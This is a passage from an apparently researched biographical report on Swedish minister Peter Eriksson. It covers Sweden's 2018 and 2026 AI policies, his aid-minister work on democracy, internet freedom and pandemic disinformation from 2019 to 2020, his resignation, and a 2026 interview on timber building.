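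Some interviewees defended the haste of 2018. One compared the first years to learning to run while putting on one's shoes. Others complained that the public sector had nothing like the Wallenberg programme, whose budget had grown to SEK 6.2 billion. Between 2019 and 2021, use of AI rose slowly, from 5.4% to 6.5% among companies with at least ten employees and from 22.5% to 26.6% among public bodies. Nobody can say how much of this was due to the national approach, because there were no targets and no comparison with what would have happened without it.

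The government still cited the 2018 goal in a Riksdag answer from the 2020/21 session (Näringsdepartementet, *Sveriges roll inom AI*, 2020). Ulf Kristersson's centre-right government then appointed an AI Commission in December 2023. Its roadmap, published in the official series for 2025, had 75 proposals. They were already under discussion in December 2024, when Zetterberg, Henriksson and Arrius argued in *Sweden's AI roadmap must start in schools* (2024) that basic digital skills had to come first. Zetterberg, the former chief digital officer, now led TechSverige. Erik Slottner, the minister for public administration, told the Riksdag that the government had already taken up several of the proposals, including research clusters and doctoral schools (Finansdepartementet, *Uppföljning av regeringens arbete med AI-kommissionens färdplan för Sverige*, 2025).

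In February 2026 the government replaced the national approach, after almost eight years, with what it called the country's first comprehensive AI strategy. The label appears in its press release, Swedish Ministry of Finance's *Sweden's first comprehensive AI strategy aims for top-10 ranking*. The main differences between the two documents, as set out in Government Offices of Sweden's *Sweden's AI Strategy* (2026), are these:

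| | 2018 national approach | 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A leader in using the opportunities of AI | Among the world's top ten AI countries |
| Measures | 15 assessments of what is needed | A separate action plan with measures, timeframes and responsible actors |
| Agencies in charge | None | DIGG and the Post and Telecom Authority |
| Follow-up | None specified | Every year |

The new goal is easier to test than the old one, but the strategy does not name the ranking to be used for measuring it. The choice matters because Burden and colleagues found that Sweden ranked 19th in one international AI index and 14th in another.

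The strategy also has more concrete projects, including an "AI workshop" where public bodies can develop and test AI on shared, secure infrastructure. The government planned to lay its foundations in 2026 and have it fully working by 2030. It also announced a national coordinator for Swedish language models and a law to make it easier for agencies to share data.

The government now put more weight on simpler rules and wanted to delay new EU requirements until the necessary standards were ready. But it also mentioned fears that AI might lead to "future existential risks", which the 2018 document had not done, and wrote that such concerns needed to be taken seriously. In that passage, it responded to them by offering guidance, information and a basic understanding of how to use AI securely.

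## What did he do and say as aid minister and afterwards?

In January 2019 Eriksson became minister for international development cooperation at the Ministry for Foreign Affairs. He succeeded Isabella Lövin, another Green, and took charge of Sweden's aid to poorer countries. Sida, a government agency, manages most of this aid. Margot Wallström, and from September 2019 Ann Linde, both Social Democrats, were responsible for foreign policy as a whole as foreign minister.

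Swedish aid followed the 2030 Agenda, the UN's 17 goals for sustainable development, and its principle that no one should be left behind. The Swedish government's *Sweden is scaling up its efforts to leave no one behind* (2020) lists seven ways to apply this principle, including human rights, gender equality and a transition to climate-neutral economies.

### Aid at 1% of national income

Sweden already gave 1% of its gross national income in aid when Eriksson became aid minister, and he defended that level. In March 2019 he wrote in the newspaper Dagens Nyheter that Sweden was keeping to 1% while other countries cut back. The Swedish foreign ministry also published the article.

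In the article, Eriksson announced another SEK 250 million for Eastern Europe, the Western Balkans and Turkey in 2019, including SEK 150 million for democracy. The government moved the money from elsewhere in the budget. Sweden was then giving about SEK 210 million a year to Ukraine and SEK 115–120 million each to Moldova, Georgia and Belarus. Armenia, which had changed government in a "velvet revolution" in 2018, would now get its own aid programme. Eriksson argued that reforms, especially of the courts and against corruption, were the best defence against Russian attempts to destabilise these countries.

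In October 2019 the government raised its contribution to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria to SEK 950 million a year, or SEK 2.85 billion for 2020–2022. This was Sweden's second-largest contribution to an international organisation, after its support for the World Bank. Eriksson said that Sweden would expect more from the fund in return, particularly on prevention, human rights, and sexual and reproductive health.

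He made two further announcements during the pandemic, in autumn 2020:

- **Hunger:** SEK 170 million for the World Food Programme, the International Fund for Agricultural Development and Sida's humanitarian work. The money came from the regular aid budget.
- **Sexual and reproductive health:** SEK 140 million, of which SEK 100 million went to the Global Fund and SEK 40 million to Sida's work in sub-Saharan Africa.

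Eriksson also argued for core funding, which UN bodies can spend where they need it most. In UN Women's *Interview with Peter Eriksson, Minister for International Development Cooperation of Sweden* (2020), he called it the backbone of the UN system and said it had reportedly helped organisations redirect money when the pandemic began. But only USD 13 million of the USD 56 million Sweden gave UN Women in 2019 was core funding.

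He returned to climate ideas from his years as party spokesperson. In 2009 he had wanted to limit the extraction of fossil fuels. In May 2019 he told other EU ministers that Sweden would work to stop the EU's aid budget from investing in fossil energy, and the government proposed that the World Bank also phase out its support for fossil energy. That September he presented a Swedish contribution of SEK 8 billion to the Green Climate Fund for 2020–2023. In a speech in May 2020 he again called for a "Green New Deal", this time for the whole world.

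The OECD's committee of aid donors reviewed Swedish aid in 2018 and 2019. Its chair, Susanna Moorehead, called Sweden "a generous and principled donor", but advised it to coordinate humanitarian aid, long-term development and conflict prevention better. Given the dates of the review, the committee was largely judging the policy Eriksson inherited.

### The Drive for Democracy

The government announced the Drive for Democracy in its 2019 statement of foreign policy. Linde and Eriksson presented it to the Riksdag's Committee on Foreign Affairs on 21 November that year. Swedish diplomats were to stand up for democracy in all their work, including security and trade, as they were to do for gender equality under the government's "feminist foreign policy".

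The Government of Sweden defined democracy broadly, to include free elections, independent courts and media, working parliaments, social rights and an absence of corruption. Its democracy initiative involved more aid for democracy, a new network for discussing it with other countries, and "Democracy Talks" between embassies and young people. The ministry described its priorities as "starting points and inspiration" for the embassies. It set no measurable targets for these priorities, so the results are difficult to judge.

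When the pandemic came, the ministers turned the initiative to the issue of emergency powers. On 8 April 2020 Eriksson and Linde met online with Michelle Bachelet, the UN's human rights chief, and senior officials from three European organisations. They discussed the risk that governments would use the virus as a pretext to restrict rights. Swedish embassies also monitored how the pandemic affected democracy.

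That September, Eriksson, Linde and seven other Nordic ministers signed a joint article, *Human rights and democracy key to leaving no one behind* (Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2020). They wanted governments to protect independent media and to work with technology companies and civil society to counter disinformation.

### Internet freedom

As aid minister, Eriksson was no longer responsible for digital policy, but he continued to write about technology. On 16 and 17 May 2019, Sida held the Stockholm Internet Forum, a conference on the internet and development. Its theme was "Shrinking Democratic Space Online", according to Digital Watch's *Stockholm Internet Forum 2019 (SIF19)*. About 500 people from around 100 countries took part.

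Eriksson, Wallström and Carin Jämtin, the head of Sida, then wrote an article, which the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs published on 11 June as *Internet freedom in decline – a threat to our democracy*. They began by saying that internet freedom had declined for the eighth year in a row. They named no source, but the number matches the annual count by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedom. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reported a 16th consecutive year of decline.

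The three wrote that states were increasingly able to shut down the internet, and that journalists and human rights defenders faced physical and digital attacks. Authoritarian states were using advanced tools to recruit supporters, polarise opinion and silence opponents. Automated information flows, data collection, disinformation campaigns and the "opportunities and challenges regarding artificial intelligence" had gone from peripheral to central issues for society.

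That was their only reference to AI. They did not explain how AI contributed to the problem or suggest any rules for it. The 2018 national approach had at least linked AI to disinformation.

Their main demand was for "clear requirements" on the large companies that dominated social media. They argued that society should not leave responsibility for public debate to companies. They did not say what the requirements should be or who should enforce them, but called for international commitments and for discussions between states, companies, civil society and people who depend on the internet. This would be difficult because, as the three acknowledged, some of the governments that would have to agree were running disinformation campaigns themselves.

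They were still optimistic about the technology. They wrote that the internet had opened up closed societies and created jobs, and that half the world's population did not yet have access to it. Sida was helping more people get connected, but the kind of internet those people would find was "up to us".

### The pandemic "infodemic"

On 28 May 2020 Eriksson and Achim Steiner, the head of the UN Development Programme (UNDP), published *Curing the world of the 'infodemic'* (Eriksson and Steiner, 2020) on Devex, a news site about development. They took the term "infodemic" from the World Health Organization. It means an overabundance of information, some of it false, that makes reliable guidance hard to find. One of their examples was the claim that 5G networks spread COVID-19. Eriksson had promoted 5G in Sweden eighteen months earlier, as digital minister.

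They argued that fake remedies could kill, that false rumours fed violence against vulnerable groups, and that misinformation crossed borders and therefore needed a global response. They proposed three things:

- **Digital tools:** wider use of technology to detect false information and remove unlawful content. They also welcomed WhatsApp's decision to limit how often users could forward a message.
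- **Support for the media:** closer cooperation between media, governments, technology companies and civil society on regulation, self-regulation, professional standards and media literacy. UNESCO, for instance, was helping 25 community radio stations in eastern and southern Africa to improve their coverage of the pandemic.
- **New partnerships:** help for national authorities to spread correct information. Sweden and UNDP planned a project in 20 countries that would draw on the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency's experience of crises.

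In their first proposal, Eriksson and Steiner wanted to detect what was false but remove only what was unlawful. This rule protects people who are merely mistaken, but it would allow censorship in a country where criticising the government is illegal. Although they cited Bachelet's warning that some countries had used the outbreak to stifle criticism, they did not explain how to keep such governments from misusing the tools.

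Eriksson and Steiner's best evidence was for local communication. During the 2018 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, rumours made people distrust medical workers, and they considered the UN's work with local communities crucial to containing the disease. This supports Sweden's funding of rural radio stations there, but it is little evidence of whether software can stop rumours online. They did not mention AI, although checking material on the scale they described, 500 hours of video uploaded to YouTube every minute, would probably require it.

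### From competitiveness to democracy

As digital minister, Eriksson had mostly presented technology as a matter of competitiveness. In a March 2017 article in Dagens Industri, he called the digitalisation of Europe an *ödesfråga* (a fateful issue) for its competitiveness. Two years later, in Dagens Nyheter, he used the same word for democracy and the climate. He was the only author of both articles, so the wording was presumably his own. The change of subject may reflect his change of job, since ministers usually write about their own area.

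The texts also differ in whom he saw as the problem. In 2017 it was European governments that held back digital change. In 2019 and 2020 it was authoritarian states, people who spread false information and, to some extent, social media companies. He was already concerned about election manipulation before he became aid minister, and had planned to discuss it with Google and Facebook in April 2018.

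In other ways his position had hardly changed. He objected to a robot tax in 2017, and in a 2019 article on the internet he and his co-authors wrote that digital threats must not "make us passive". In both cases he wanted politicians to steer technology without holding it back.

He wrote most of these texts with other people:

| Date | Where it appeared | Signed with | On technology |
|---|---|---|---|
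| March 2017 | Dagens Industri | Nobody | Europe must digitalise to compete |
| March 2019 | Dagens Nyheter | Nobody | Independent journalism against disinformation |
| June 2019 | Foreign ministry's website | Wallström and Jämtin | Requirements for social media companies; AI a central issue |
| April 2020 | Svenska Dagbladet | Linde and Anna Hallberg, the trade minister | EU cooperation against disinformation |
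| May 2020 | Devex | Steiner | Detection tools, media support, partnerships |
| September 2020 | Foreign ministry's website | Eight other Nordic ministers | Work with technology companies against disinformation |

The Dagens Nyheter article is therefore the best evidence of what he himself thought as aid minister. In it he wrote that propaganda, often from Russia, could undermine politics in several nearby countries, and that in some of them oligarchs controlled all the major television channels and newspapers. His answer was to support independent investigative journalism. He did not mention social media companies or AI. He endorsed the 2019 demand for requirements on companies by signing it, but any of the three could have proposed it.

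In the government's statement of foreign policy in February 2020, Linde told the Riksdag that rapid advances in AI and cyber security were creating new challenges where competitiveness, trade and security policy met. She also said that Sweden was pushing for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that could not meet the requirements of international law. This was government policy while Eriksson was a minister, but the speech was Linde's.

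### The resignation

Eriksson resigned on 17 December 2020, with immediate effect. He said that after three decades in politics it was time to "leave room for new green voices" (Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Today, Minister Peter Eriksson announces that he is resigning*, 2020). He called the aid post perhaps the most meaningful thing he had done. The day before, he had been due to speak at the launch of the UN's Human Development Report.

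Lövin temporarily took over his duties. In February 2021 Löfven reshuffled the cabinet, and Per Olsson Fridh, Eriksson's former state secretary, became aid minister. Bloomberg's *Swedish PM reshuffles cabinet ahead of election* (2021) reported that two ministers had asked to resign, probably Eriksson and Lövin. Per Bolund took over Lövin's post as environment minister. Bloomberg also mentioned the debate over Sweden's handling of the pandemic and the fragile coalition with the Greens, but neither explains why Eriksson left when he did. No known press report contradicts his own explanation.

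### Since 2020

Eriksson has since stepped back from national politics. His only known substantial public statement from these years is his July 2026 interview with van Leeuwen, mainly about housing, timber and climate.

He said he would like far more building in wood. He argued that it would be good for the climate and that forest owners often earned more from advanced timber products than from basic ones. He was more interested in schools and hospitals made of healthy materials than in very tall wooden buildings. He also favoured industrial methods, citing a company in Kalix that makes complete bathrooms in a factory and sells them across northern Europe. He admitted he did not know the details of timber policy in Finland and Austria, which van Leeuwen considered ahead of Sweden.

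Swedish developers must declare a new building's climate impact, but the state does not limit it. Eriksson said that "we" had introduced this system, which must have meant the government or his party, because the law took effect in January 2022, a year after he resigned. He said that limits or stronger incentives would have been interesting. He criticised the current government for cutting fuel taxes, which he said had made Sweden's climate goals much harder to reach. In his view, the country's greatest environmental need was to replace petrol and diesel on the roads with electricity and biogas.

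Van Leeuwen did not ask about AI, and Eriksson did not bring it up. Eriksson has made no known statement on AI, its risks or its regulation since he left the government, though he may have made one in a less prominent place. His current view is therefore unknown.
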